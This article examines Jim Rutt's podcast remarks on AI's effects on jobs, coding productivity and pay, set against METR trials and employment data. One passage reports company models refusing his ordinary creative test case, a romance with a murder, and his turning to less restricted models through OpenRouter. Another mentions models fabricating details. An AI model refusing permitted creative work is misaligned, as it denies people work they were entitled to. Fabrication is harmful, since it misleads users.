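# Jim Rutt on AI, automation and the disruption of work and the economy

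## Jim Rutt, his podcast and the ideas he brings to the question of work

Jim Rutt (1953–2026) was an American technology executive who, after he retired, hosted The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast of long interviews about science, technology, politics and social systems. In his last years he often talked on the show about large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude that learn from huge amounts of text to write, answer questions and produce code. Some of these discussions were about work, including which jobs the models would take over, what would happen to pay, and who would own the wealth if machines did most of the producing. Rutt drew on his own daily use of the models, what executives told him, and economic reasoning. For policy, he relied mostly on thought experiments. His reports of what the models did for him deserve more trust than his guesses about how to fund a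 country without wages.

### An employer's view of work

Rutt earned a management degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1975. In 1997 Thomson, the information company that later became Thomson Reuters, made him its first chief technology officer, according to a biography from the Krasnow Institute at George Mason University. Two years later he became chief executive of Network Solutions, which ran the system of internet addresses ending in .com, .net and .org. He negotiated its sale to Verisign, a deal worth $15 billion according to *Jim Rutt*, Virginia Tech's page about him as a late member of one of its advisory boards. From 2002 to 2004 he was a researcher in residence at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre in New Mexico that studies complex systems, and he later became its chairman.

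Rutt also had experience in software and hiring. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 231*, he said he had designed online products since 1980, starting at what he called the first consumer online service. In *Transcript of EP 317*, he said thousands of people had worked for him, and he drew on that experience to argue that people, like AI, are not all that reliable. Lisa Buckingham, a human resources executive who had once worked for him, was a guest on the show in 2026. In *Transcript of EP 344*, he recalled interviewing candidates for at least ninety minutes, asking them odd questions and ignoring their grades.

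All this makes him a good witness on some things. He had been responsible for deciding whether machines were worth buying, and he could tell a working program from a sales pitch. But none of his posts was in labour economics, and running a large company does not teach anyone what will happen to employment across a whole country. He also saw work from the side of the people who pay for it. He was an enthusiast with a financial stake in technology, and he was open about it. He invested in young technology companies, and he told the interviewer Spencer Greenberg, in Clearer Thinking's *Large language models, deep peace, and the meaning crisis* (2023), that he would probably put some of his own money into open-source language models.

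### Game A, Game B and the multipolar trap

Rutt's views on jobs are part of a broader, more pessimistic outlook. He believed that the present social, political and economic order, which he called "Game A", would destroy itself, though he did not claim to know how. Talking to The Jim Rutt Show's guest host in 2024, he listed possible causes including nanotechnology, AI, global warming and an accidental virus that might kill half the people it infected. He also thought AI would bring on the other causes sooner.

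Rutt and others had been trying to design "Game B", a "comprehensive alternative to our current sociopolitical economic operating system". In Life Itself's *In Memoriam Jim Rutt*, a former interviewer called him a "GameB pioneer". Rutt traced the idea back to his 2015 essay, "In Search of the Fifth Attractor". In the study of complex systems, an attractor is a state towards which a system tends to drift. One attractor in the essay was a society in which big business and big finance hold all the power. Game B was still a project when he talked about AI risk in 2024, and he spent far longer that day on what was wrong with Game A than on how Game B would run.

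In Rutt's account, the multipolar trap drives Game A towards trouble. In such a trap, competition forces everyone to adopt a strategy that leaves them all worse off. He explained it on The Jim Rutt Show in 2025 to David Shapiro, a former automation engineer who writes about AI and the economy. In his explanation, several groups follow strategy X and get along tolerably, with some doing a little better than others. Then one group switches to strategy Y, which gives it a strong advantage in the short term, and the rest have to copy it or lose. Once everyone has switched, the advantage is gone and they are all worse off than under X.

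His example was the move from foraging to farming. Suppose a band of foragers lives well enough, and the people in the next valley take up agriculture. The farmers can now feed ten times as many people on the same land, and for parts of the year the crops need no attention, so the men are free to raid. Even if foraging was the better life, the foragers have to start farming too, or the farmers will kill or absorb them.

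Either band does best if it farms while its neighbours forage. The next best outcome is for both to forage, then for both to farm, and the worst is to forage beside farmers. A band therefore does better by farming, whatever its neighbours do. So both farm and end up with their third-best outcome, although both would do better if both foraged. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Shapiro preferred the term "Nash equilibrium", which means a state in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and he thought that talk of multipolar traps overcomplicated existing theory. He was right that the mechanics are old, but many Nash equilibria are harmless, such as everyone driving on the same side of the road. Rutt needed a term for the bad ones because he wanted to explain how a change can spread even when it hurts nearly everyone it reaches.

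The claim that everyone ends up worse off is the weak part of the argument. Rutt accepted it for farming only "for the moment", after Shapiro had brought up the diseases people caught from livestock and the injuries caused by repetitive labour. On his other example, Japan's rush to industrialise to avoid foreign conquest, Rutt said he did not know whether the country had been right. The trap explains why a group can't easily refuse a new technology, but showing that the group loses by accepting it requires separate evidence.

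That gap matters once the trap reaches the workplace. Rutt said on The Jim Rutt Show in 2024 that commercial artists had to take up image generators such as Midjourney, work only for the highest-paying clients, or lose their customers to artists who used the generators. Artists clearly face pressure to adopt these tools, but it is less clear that the result is harmful. Cheaper pictures benefit the people who buy them, and whether artists as a group lose depends on how many more pictures people order at the lower price.

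Rutt concluded that nobody was going to stop developing AI. If the United States slowed its work, he expected China to press on, and he saw some truth in the fear of what would follow if China reached superintelligence first. When prominent people signed a letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause in the development of large models, he compared it, on Clearer Thinking, to a mouse urinating on the blade of a bulldozer. His more practical reason was that the methods were public and a single cryptocurrency millionaire could pay for the computing. In his later remarks about jobs, he takes the arrival of the technology for granted and asks what people should do about it.

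### Jobs on his list of AI risks

In March 2024 Rutt had Vance Crowe, a communications strategist and fellow podcaster, interview him on The Jim Rutt Show about what might go wrong with AI. The episode, *EP 231 Vance Crowe Interviews Jim Rutt on AI Risk* (2024), came out on 27 March.

His list began with superintelligence, a machine so much cleverer than people that it might enslave them or wipe them out. The next risk was people using existing AI for bad ends, such as police surveillance, personalised propaganda, fraud and biological weapons. He also named the loss of human skills as people hand them over to machines, and the "flood of sludge", his term for junk put online to sell advertising or spread conspiracy theories. Another risk was what he called epistemological decay, the decline of a society's ability to tell what is true. He added governments that understand too little to respond,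 and the general speeding-up of Game A. Unemployment and inequality shared one entry, which Rutt called "a real simple one" and mentioned only when Crowe asked what was left. He ended the conversation with nine risks, having added one without renumbering, and the next year he remembered the list as seven.

On that single entry, he was unsure whether total employment would fall, and more confident that incomes would grow further apart. He worried about the quality of work as well as the quantity. Crowe had brought up the anthropologist David Graeber's idea of "bullshit jobs", which mean nothing to the people who do them, and Rutt responded by citing Karl Marx. A blacksmith in 1780 could make a whole nail from raw iron and took satisfaction in it. Factories then split the job among several workers, who each repeated one step and lost that satisfaction. Rutt thought AI could do the same to office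 work, perhaps faster, if machines handled most of the detail and left people with whatever remained. The analogy is fair, but he offered no evidence that this had begun to happen.

When Crowe asked which dangers were most likely, Rutt chose epistemological decay, combined with a system of government that dated from 1787, rather than job losses. He rated it the "number one risk to cause a very major screw up". His reasoning was roughly that language models make it easy to produce false or misleading text in endless variations, and that people absorb it, as he believed they had absorbed bad information about vaccines during the COVID pandemic. Eventually, he thought, neither the public nor the politicians it elects can make reasonable judgements about where society is going. His evidence was mainly an impression that "everything seems to be screwing up a hell of a lot more", so his ranking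 shows what he feared most but is weak evidence of how likely it was.

Rutt also said that unless people repaired their capacity to govern, they had very little hope of dealing with any of the other risks. This affects how to read him on work, because mass unemployment would be a political problem as much as an economic one, and he had already given up on the institutions that would have to solve it.

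Rutt paid more attention to jobs over time. In the spring of 2023, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, he sorted AI risk into three groups for the philosopher Forrest Landry: runaway superintelligence, people doing bad things with weaker AI, and the speeding-up of Game A. Unemployment was not a separate group, but a year later he gave it its own entry. By the summer of 2025 he was suggesting to Shapiro that they assume somebody would take care of the extinction problem, and he spent most of an episode on what would happen to the economy after that. This does not mean that he had changed his ranking of the risks, because a host's subjects depend on who is publishing what, and Shapiro had just written some 250 pages on a world without jobs.

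### What he said, and what his guests said

Most of what Rutt said about work comes from three episodes. He recorded the conversation with Crowe around 20 March 2024, since he mentioned that Nvidia had announced its Blackwell chips two days before. The Jim Rutt Show released the Shapiro episode, *EP 317 David Shapiro on Post-Labor Economics* (2025), on 12 August 2025, but they spoke a little earlier, because Rutt was still looking forward to GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August. He was already raving about Kiro, a programming tool that Amazon had introduced in mid-July. The interview with Buckingham appeared on 26 May 2026. Rutt died at home the next day, according to *Remembering Jim Rutt (1953–2026)* (2026), a tribute from another podcast, No Way Out. There is also a second conversation with Shapiro, about AI as a tool for research and writing, and the 2023 interview with Greenberg.

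Crowe and Greenberg interviewed Rutt, so the claims there are his own. When Rutt hosted Shapiro, most of the theory came from Shapiro, including the argument that companies are heading towards having almost no employees and the whole scheme for replacing wages with income from property. Buckingham also did much of the talking in her episode, although Rutt said a good deal about companies he knew.

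The show published its transcripts as rough, unrevised text and asked readers to check them before quoting. The Shapiro transcript repeats whole passages and misspells Kiro as "Keyro". The speakers' names are also sometimes swapped. In the Buckingham transcript, "Jim" says that technology has transformed 1.1 billion jobs in twelve months and asks for a reaction. "Lisa" replies that she wrote a Substack essay in which cheaper software leads to more programmers. The notes to The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 344 Lisa Buckingham on Hiring for the AI Era* (2026) confirm that this argument was Rutt's, so Buckingham was the one who quoted the 1.1 billion figure.

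Even when the names are correct, a "yep" from Rutt is weak evidence of what he thought. Hosts agree to keep the conversation moving and to let listeners hear the best of the guest's work, and they can't dispute every sentence. Rutt was less deferential than most. He argued with Landry over whether a theorem in computer science ruled out safe AI, and he told Shapiro that digital currencies were no help to people who had no income to spend. His failure to object is therefore slightly stronger evidence of agreement than another host's would be. The strongest evidence, though, is what he brought up unprompted. For example, he said he had not seen the multipolar trap in Shapiro's essays and introduced it himself, to a cool reception.

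Some passages mix premises with forecasts. Halfway through the Shapiro interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt proposed that they "stipulate" that automation would meet no barriers, so that they could discuss the consequences. This was a premise for discussion, not a prediction. But in the same remark he also forecast how many years automation would take.

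## What Rutt reports from using AI and from talking to companies

Rutt began using ChatGPT within two days of its release in November 2022. He said on The Jim Rutt Show in 2024 that his first serious use of it was to write a letter resigning from an advisory board. He typed half a paragraph about what he wanted to say, read the letter it produced and sent it. He also gave it an assignment from his last year of high school, comparing Melville's *Billy Budd* with Conrad's *Lord Jim*, and thought the essay would have earned about a B.

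### A film script in twenty hours

In March 2024, Rutt described a program he had just finished for writing film scripts, which used 11 different language models. He said a person could use it to write the script of a two-hour film in about 20 hours, compared with maybe 500 by hand. He put the quality at "low journeyman level", meaning competent but undistinguished professional work, and even that took a fair amount of human involvement. When he let the program run alone, it still produced a script, but not a compelling one.

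The two times imply a 25-fold saving, which is hard to take at face value. Rutt did not describe timing anyone on the same script both ways, and a writer who spends 500 hours may well produce something better than low journeyman work. His test without a human is more informative, because he had built the program and had reason to want it to succeed. He concluded that the tools amplified human talent but still needed a person to supply the spark. He didn't know how long that would last, and thought a machine might be able to write a formulaic police drama.

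Rutt had worked on the program, ScriptHelper, with the entrepreneur Adam B. Levine. When they talked again in March 2025, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 289*, Rutt was still annoyed that the big companies' models refused to help with one of his standard test cases, a slightly spicy romance with a murder in it. The refusals pushed him towards OpenRouter, a service that gave him access to less restricted models. Some of the program's limits therefore came from company policy rather than lack of ability.

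These results are now out of date. Current models can produce a complete feature-length draft from a short brief, though it may not make a good film. Some software companies still prefer to sell AI as an assistant. No Film School's *Scriptlaunch Review* describes a "co-pilot" that helps writers refine their own scripts and does not write scenes for them. Customers for such a product want to do the writing themselves, so its design is poor evidence of what the models could do alone.

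### From three times faster to ten

Rutt also used AI to write ScriptHelper's code, which took him 400 to 500 hours. He estimated in 2024 that ChatGPT had made him at least three times faster. He designed the overall structure himself, then kept a ChatGPT window or two open and asked for one function (a small piece of code that does a single job) at a time. He thought the gain was probably larger for him than for a full-time programmer, who would already know more of the obscure software libraries.

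His estimate in March 2025 was "at least 5x". He was building an app prototype, about a tenth as elaborate as ScriptHelper, with Flutter, a toolkit he had never used. He worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and let the model write and edit all the code. He had also tried a tool that worked more independently, which he compared to a very bright fifteen-year-old who had learned to code three months earlier and taken a double dose of Adderall. It built a fairly complicated website with little help, but Cursor did better on fiddlier work.

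That summer he was using models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to criticise a scientific paper he had been working on for a long time. He told Shapiro on The Jim Rutt Show that it was like having a postdoc on his shoulder, or rather an army of them, since he could put four or five to work on different questions at once. He admitted that the models sometimes made things up.

By May 2026, the figure given on The Jim Rutt Show had reached seven to ten times for people who know what they are doing, particularly on early-stage projects. It comes from the mislabelled answer about his Substack essay.

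The numbers describe different things, though they look like a rising curve. The first was for a large program that Rutt designed himself, the second for a small prototype in an unfamiliar toolkit, and the third for skilled people in favourable conditions. The tools did improve over those two years, but an unfamiliar toolkit makes AI look especially good because working without AI would include the time needed to learn the toolkit. Rutt had only postponed that learning. He planned to study the code once the prototype worked, and until then he feared that changing one thing would break everything.

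An estimate made at that point leaves out the later cost of fixing and maintaining the code, which programmers call technical debt. Rutt discussed technical debt with the software architect Daniel Rodriguez in The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 300 Daniel Rodriguez on AI-Assisted Software Development* (2025).

### What happened when researchers timed programmers

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known test of such claims. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who maintained large, established open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks that needed doing, and a virtual coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models.

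The researchers measured the change in average completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A negative S means that AI saved time. Working five times faster would give −80%, and ten times faster −90%. The programmers expected −24% beforehand and estimated −20% afterwards, but the measured result was +19%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, and the programmers thought it had taken about 80.

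Screen recordings suggested that with AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions. They knew their projects so well that the model's help added little, and it lacked much of the unwritten knowledge they relied on.

Rutt made his fivefold estimate while this trial was under way, using the same editor. Both results can be right, because his project was small, new and unfamiliar to him, whereas the trial's projects averaged over a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues say their findings are consistent with large gains on small new projects. They also cite an earlier experiment in which programmers with AI built a very basic web server in 56% less time, or a little more than twice as fast. One participant recalled in *I was one of the developers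 in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he left large, open-ended new projects out of the trial because they were hard to package as tasks, even though AI might have helped more with them. Rutt's condition about early-stage projects is therefore important.

The trial casts more doubt on his method. Each of his multiples compares the time he spent with his estimate of how long the project would have taken without AI, because he never did the same project without it. The programmers in the trial had to make the same kind of estimate, and they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. They had predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, so the problem was in judging AI's effect rather than in estimating generally. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

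An error of that size would still leave Rutt with a real improvement, though. The programmers took about one and a half times as long on their tasks as they believed. If Rutt was equally overoptimistic, his fivefold gain would shrink to about 3.4 and his threefold gain to about two. This is only an illustration, since there is no particular reason to think his error was the same size.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten who had also taken part in the first trial finished 18% sooner with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% sooner to 9% later. The 47 newcomers finished 4% sooner with AI, with an interval from 15% sooner to 9% later. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

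METR considers the results unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers would not join because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided tasks that, by their own guess, would take two hours with AI and 20 without. That would be a tenfold gain, the top of Rutt's range, but the design of the trial kept such tasks out. For the tasks that did enter the trial, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, estimated a time saving of 6% overall and 25% for the programmer whom AI helped most.

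Neither trial covers the tools that programmers had in May 2026, so Rutt's latest figure remains untested. In a survey closer to that date, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much faster AI made them and, separately, how much more valuable it made their work, as they, their team or their managers would judge it. Among 349 people, the median answer was three times for speed but only 1.4 to two times for value, according to *METR’s latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier* (2026). These self-reports have the same weaknesses as Rutt's, but they show that even enthusiastic users see a difference between working faster and getting more done that matters.

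One explanation is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A manager who makes a chart in an hour instead of a day has gained little if nobody needed the chart. The amount of code produced is no better a guide than time saved. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) recommends looking at defects, security, ease of maintenance and the time from request to delivery, none of which Rutt's multiples measure.

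### What executives told him

Rutt's other source was conversations with executives. He rarely named them or their companies, so outsiders can't check what they told him, but they could see things he couldn't see from his own use of AI. He told Buckingham that some of the more forward-thinking companies were merging the jobs of programmer and product manager, the person who decides what a product should do. He said product managers could now build their own prototypes instead of struggling to get programmers to make what they wanted. He limited this claim to some kinds of business and to work up to the prototype stage.

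He also said that the dashboards companies use to track their figures cost a tenth of what they did before LLMs, or perhaps a hundredth. He wanted salespeople to know this because many customers did not realise what they could now ask for. He thought selling would be hard to automate any time soon, but gave little reason beyond saying that someone has to tell the product team what customers need, and that this matters more when everything moves faster.

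Outside the technology industry, Rutt heard about many failed AI projects, particularly big ones. Some had attempted too much, often because consultants oversold the models. Others had attempted too little, because technical staff chose small projects that were easy to finish but made no difference to the business. He called the problem "what, when" and said it would be his top question for 2026 if he were a senior executive. The chief executive usually lacks the technical background to answer it, and the technology chief doesn't know the business well enough, so he would have them work on it together with the sales organisation. The advice is sensible, but the diagnosis is almost impossible to disprove, because after any failure someone can say that the project was too big or too small.

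Rutt said that since the week ChatGPT came out he had been telling managers to hire good liberal arts graduates to write prompts, because philosophers, historians and English majors use words precisely. In 2025 he thought an analytical philosopher was probably worth more to a software team than an entry-level programmer, and would cost less. For one large project he had himself hired a man with a master's degree in short-story writing, who proved brilliant at talking to people and turning what they said into exact instructions.

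One good hire is weak evidence, and Rutt had liked the idea long before LLMs. In 1999 he helped Buckingham survey 100 technology chiefs for her university thesis, which asked whether liberal arts majors could solve the dot-com industry's shortage of workers. She recalled that the chiefs overwhelmingly said yes. LLMs may also be starting to do some of the prompt writer's work. To get an LLM to write in his voice, Rutt had it draft a style guide from his past work, then edited the guide and attached it to later prompts.

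### Why a faster task is not yet a lost job

Executives who were trying to introduce AI into large organisations told Rutt that bureaucracy had become their biggest source of loss. As he described it, a job that once took five people a year now took two people a month. That thirtyfold reduction in labour is well beyond his own estimate for programmers and is probably a best case. Even if the real gain is much smaller, his point that delays matter more when work is faster still holds, because a month spent waiting for approval adds about 8% to a year-long project but doubles the length of a one-month project.

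The same arithmetic applies to a single job. Dubach (2026), a technology commentator, puts writing code at 25% to 35% of the work of making software. Suppose it is 30%, and AI makes that part ten times faster. A 100-hour project then takes 73 hours, three for the code and 70 for everything else, so the team is about 1.4 times as fast. A tenfold gain in coding therefore does not let an employer dismiss nine programmers out of ten, though the team's real gain may be larger because AI tools can also find and correct errors, as the one Rutt tried in 2025 did.

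Records of AI use can mislead in a similar way. METR (2026) estimated the time that seven of its staff saved with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but warned that the figure probably overstated the total benefit because the records left out the work they did without AI. Buckingham gave Rutt a much lower figure of seven and a half hours saved per week, without citing a source. An employer can use that time, about a fifth of a 40-hour week, to cut staff, take on more work or let people check the results more carefully.

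Merged jobs and smaller teams bear more directly on job losses than any of the speed estimates, because they change how many people a project needs. If two people can do the work of five, the company needs three fewer people on that project. Whether it keeps those three depends on how many more projects it starts once each one costs less, and Rutt argued both sides of that question.

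## Rutt's arguments about how many jobs AI will replace, set against employment data

Rutt's view of job losses from AI has shifted. In March 2024 he was unsure whether AI would reduce the total number of jobs. In the summer of 2025 he gave a timetable for machines to take over almost all work. In May 2026 he said demand for programmers might fall or rise.

### From doubt to a timetable

In 2024 Rutt told Crowe that some sectors would certainly lose work, but that growth elsewhere might make up for it. On The Jim Rutt Show he pointed out that US unemployment had been below 4% for more than two years, for the first time since the 1960s, even though companies were already using AI. He also recalled that the economist John Maynard Keynes wrongly predicted in 1930 that within a hundred years most people would work no more than 15 hours a week.

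The unemployment figure was weak evidence because ChatGPT was only 16 months old. Keynes's mistake is more instructive. He was right that people would produce far more per hour, but they mostly used the gain to consume more instead of working less. Rutt's later argument about software depends on people again using higher productivity to consume more.

In a 2025 conversation, Rutt asked Shapiro to assume that automation would meet no barriers. On that assumption, Rutt estimated that automating cognitive work would take three to five years, or until 2028 to 2030. For physical work, he accepted Shapiro's range of ten to twenty years and thought that humanoid robots would start to "really bite" after about ten, when they would be very good and very cheap.

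The dates look like his real opinion rather than part of the assumption. Rutt, not Shapiro, proposed the figure of three to five years. Earlier in the conversation on The Jim Rutt Show, he had said the switch from labour to machines, which usually takes a generation, would be "shockingly faster" this time. He probably did expect AI to become capable of most office work by about 2030. It is less clear that he expected employers to have replaced most office workers by then. In May 2026 he still thought sales jobs would be hard to automate any time soon, and selling is largely cognitive work.

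His timetable had also shortened. In 2024 he guessed that artificial general intelligence, a machine as good as people at almost everything, was 10 to 20 years away, and he doubted people who said three to five. The change seems to have come from using the tools. He liked to compare AI's progress to the history of aviation since the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, which conveys an impression but isn't a method for dating anything. For a while he had placed AI in the middle of the First World War, but in the six or eight weeks before he spoke to Shapiro it had begun to feel closer to the Second.

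### When a machine is cheaper than a worker

Shapiro argued that companies have to automate whenever they can, because a company with lower labour costs can undercut its rivals. Rutt added a test for when they will do it. An employer compares the cost of buying and maintaining a machine with the cost of the labour it replaces, then adjusts for quality. He gave the test only in words, but one way to write it is that the machine wins if

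(K ÷ H + m) ÷ q < w

K is the machine's price, H is the number of hours it will work before it wears out, and m is the hourly cost of power and repairs. The machine does q times as much useful work in an hour as a person, who costs w per hour.

If a humanoid robot cost $30,000 and worked for 15,000 hours, its purchase price would come to $2 an hour. Power and repairs at another $1 an hour would bring the total to $3, the top of the range Shapiro gave for robot labour. If the robot did half as much useful work per hour as a person, replacing an hour of human work would cost $6, much less than a worker who costs $20 an hour.

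The result depends on the assumptions, though. The worker would keep the job if the robot wore out after 3,000 hours, because it would then cost $22 for each hour of human work. The worker would also keep it if the more durable robot took up half the time of a supervisor paid $30 an hour, which would raise the cost to $36.

Rutt thought that machines often produced better quality than people. He said that American carmakers had become lazy and sloppy, and found that their cars were much better once they automated. A company might therefore automate even if it saved nothing on labour. He dismissed the idea that regulated industries would have to keep people on to take legal responsibility, since customers can sue the machine's owner.

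Rutt expected the economics of office work to shift quickly in AI's favor because models, the hardware they run on, and agents were all improving exponentially. He thought the fastest improvement was in agents, the systems that let models carry out long tasks and work together. If each trend halved the cost of a task every year, and the effects multiplied, the cost would fall to an eighth after one year and to 1/512 after three.

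Those price falls save less than they seem to, because people still have to check the AI's work. If an AI does an hour's work for $5 and a person spends $15 worth of time checking it, the total cost is $20, and making the AI free would only cut that to $15. Once the models are cheap, reliability matters more than price because the larger saving has to come from reducing the time spent on checking.

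Competition then spreads the change, as Rutt thought it was doing among commercial artists. Many people who do this kind of work freelance, so clients can replace them without dismissing anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online marketplace where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. It also cites research showing that demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%.

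### How much software the world wants

By May 2026 Rutt was warning mothers not to let their babies "grow up to be programmers". He reasoned that if skilled people could produce seven to ten times as much, companies might need far fewer of them. But he also gave the opposite argument. He said the world spent more on electricity as it became cheaper, and the same might happen with software, depending on how much of it the world needed.

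He was recalling his own Substack essay, *Jevons' Paradox and the Fate of Software Developers*, though the essay uses coal rather than electricity as its example. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain was burning more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Each unit of work took less coal, which made steam power cheaper, and people found so many new uses for it that total coal consumption rose. Rutt argues that AI likewise reduces the programming each project needs, but that there may be so many more projects that employers want more programmers.

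Whether they do depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. At an elasticity of 1, a 1% fall in price brings roughly a 1% rise in the amount people buy. Suppose each programmer produces A times as much as before and the price of software falls to 1/A of what it was. If elasticity stays constant, buyers will want A^e times as much software. Dividing by A, because each programmer now produces A times as much, gives the change in the number of programmers:

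A^e ÷ A = A^(e − 1)

With A = 7, the low end of Rutt's estimate, the results are:

| Elasticity (e) | Software bought | Programmers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6 times as much | 0.38 times as many |
| 1 | 7 times as much | no change |
| 1.5 | 18.5 times as much | 2.6 times as many |

Rutt's two forecasts are therefore the same calculation with different guesses about demand. Both probably overstate the change, because writing code is only part of making software. If coding is 30% of the work, making it seven times faster raises overall productivity by only about 35%. For the same range of elasticities, the effect on the number of programmers would then be between a 14% fall and a 16% rise. The formula also assumes that companies pass the whole saving on to customers. If they kept it as profit, prices would not fall and demand would not grow.

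Rutt expected demand for software to grow a great deal. He wrote that each new piece of software creates a need for more, as when a company builds a customer database and then wants reports, backups and a mobile version. He also thought that most businesses still had little custom software. His example was a 50-person manufacturer that runs its shop floor from spreadsheets and a whiteboard. If development cost a tenth as much, the company could afford a program that read data from its particular machines, tracked scrap and wrote its compliance documents.

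The historical record so far supports Rutt's argument. In *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, the economist DeLong (2026) describes programming as an example of the Jevons paradox, in which better tools have repeatedly made software cheaper and increased demand for programmers.

But Rutt acknowledged that the manufacturer in his example may have nobody who can say what the program should do or deal with it when it breaks, and that cheaper code does not solve this. He called this the weakest link in his argument. He still thought cost was the main obstacle and leaned towards an increase in programming jobs, but held the view "lightly". He was more confident at the beginning of the essay, where he called the idea that firms will need fewer programmers "almost certainly wrong".

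The analogy is also limited because a steam engine always needs some coal, however efficient it becomes, while an AI system that could turn a business's requirements into working software might need no programmer. Demand for software could then grow without limit and still create no programming jobs. Rutt worried about this and wrote that the developer's role might become something closer to product management. He did not expect this soon, because a model could not sit in a meeting where the sales chief and the compliance team wanted different things and the budget covered only half of what they wanted.

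### Whether new work will go to people

Shapiro accepted that earlier technologies had led to new kinds of work, and that nobody 150 years ago could have imagined a cloud engineer. But he replied that "no law of economics" requires people to do the new work. He divided what people offer employers into strength, dexterity, cognition and empathy, and argued that if machines become better, cheaper and safer at all four, companies will give the new jobs to machines as well. Workers who retrain as plumbers or welders will push down pay in those trades.

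Rutt said that crews with picks and shovels built the mountain roads near his home in the 1860s and 1870s, and that a bulldozer could now do the same work in about a week. He said 50,000 coal miners were left in the United States. People who lost that kind of work could move into jobs that required dexterity or thought, but Shapiro argues that workers displaced now may have no other kind of work to move into.

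Even so, machines that are better than people at every job would not necessarily do every job. Shapiro himself stressed that robots need batteries, chips, metal and energy, all of which cost money. As long as robots are scarce, their owners will use them where they earn most and leave other work to people. But if a robot can do a job for $6 an hour, few employers will pay a person much more than that. People might keep their jobs and still lose most of their pay, which a count of jobs would not show.

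The economist Ben Jones, of Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, is more optimistic. In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks* (2026), he argues that the slowest necessary task sets the pace of the whole process. In a minute, a computer can run a statistical analysis that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that much, because other parts of research are still slow. Automating some tasks makes the remaining ones more valuable, and people earn good money doing them. Farming once employed about half of American workers and now employs about 2%, and the rest found other work.

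Jones worries about mediocre AI. If a company replaces its call centre with a system that is slightly cheaper and somewhat worse, workers lose their jobs and customers get little in return. Much better AI would make the service so cheap and good that nearly everyone would gain. Rutt's test for when a company should switch leaves out the effects on everyone else, so a machine that only just passes it can put many people out of work for a tiny saving.

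Rutt's own reports of bureaucracy holding up faster teams fit Jones's argument well. But Jones assumes there will always be some bottleneck that machines cannot clear, and his evidence is that machines have never replaced all labour before. Shapiro agrees about the past but expects AI to be different. The answer depends on whether machines learn the remaining tasks faster than people can move into them, which can't be determined from the history of farming.

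### What happens to the jobs that remain

Rutt feared that AI would leave office workers like Marx's nail makers, repeating one small part of a job they had once done whole. Jones also thinks this could happen. A writer who enjoys inventing stories may not enjoy editing a machine's. But Jones is glad that a computer does his calculations, because he finds them boring and cares about the results. So the effect on job satisfaction depends on which tasks people lose. The merged jobs Rutt described in 2026 do not fit his fear, since a product manager who builds a prototype without waiting for a programmer does more of the whole job than before.

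In Crowe's example of one of Graeber's "bullshit jobs," a spreadsheet does accounting work that used to take a week, but the accountant keeps the job and fills the time with meetings. If this is common, steady employment is poor evidence that machines can't do the work.

Rutt also thought that people who handed over small tasks might lose larger abilities they had not noticed. People who rely on calculators can't easily multiply two-digit numbers in their heads, and he found that they also had trouble roughly estimating size. He wondered whether someone who never learns to outline an essay can still think through a complicated idea.

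Rutt had not settled the question by 2026. He told Buckingham on The Jim Rutt Show that AI copy-editing produced better writing than at least 95% of employees could do on their own. But he was uneasy that his old university, MIT, allowed AI in all coursework. A middle-school English teacher he knew had moved all writing into the classroom, and her pupils wrote reasonably well by the end of the year.

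In his essay, Rutt asks where senior software designers will come from if AI does most of the entry-level coding, since people learn design by spending years fixing real programs. He thought this possible shortage of experts received too little attention. Employment figures have changed most for young workers.

### Employment up to 2026

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to track 3.5 to 5 million full-time American employees each month. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work an LLM could plausibly do. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in their sample as a whole and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. They found no sign of widespread job losses.

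Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a 15% gap in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them.

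The affected occupations include software development and customer service. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, uses the same data to show that the number of older workers in both occupations stayed fairly stable or grew. Rutt said in March 2024 that companies would be able to automate customer service fully within a year or two. Whether or not the technology arrived by then, most customer service jobs still existed in 2026.

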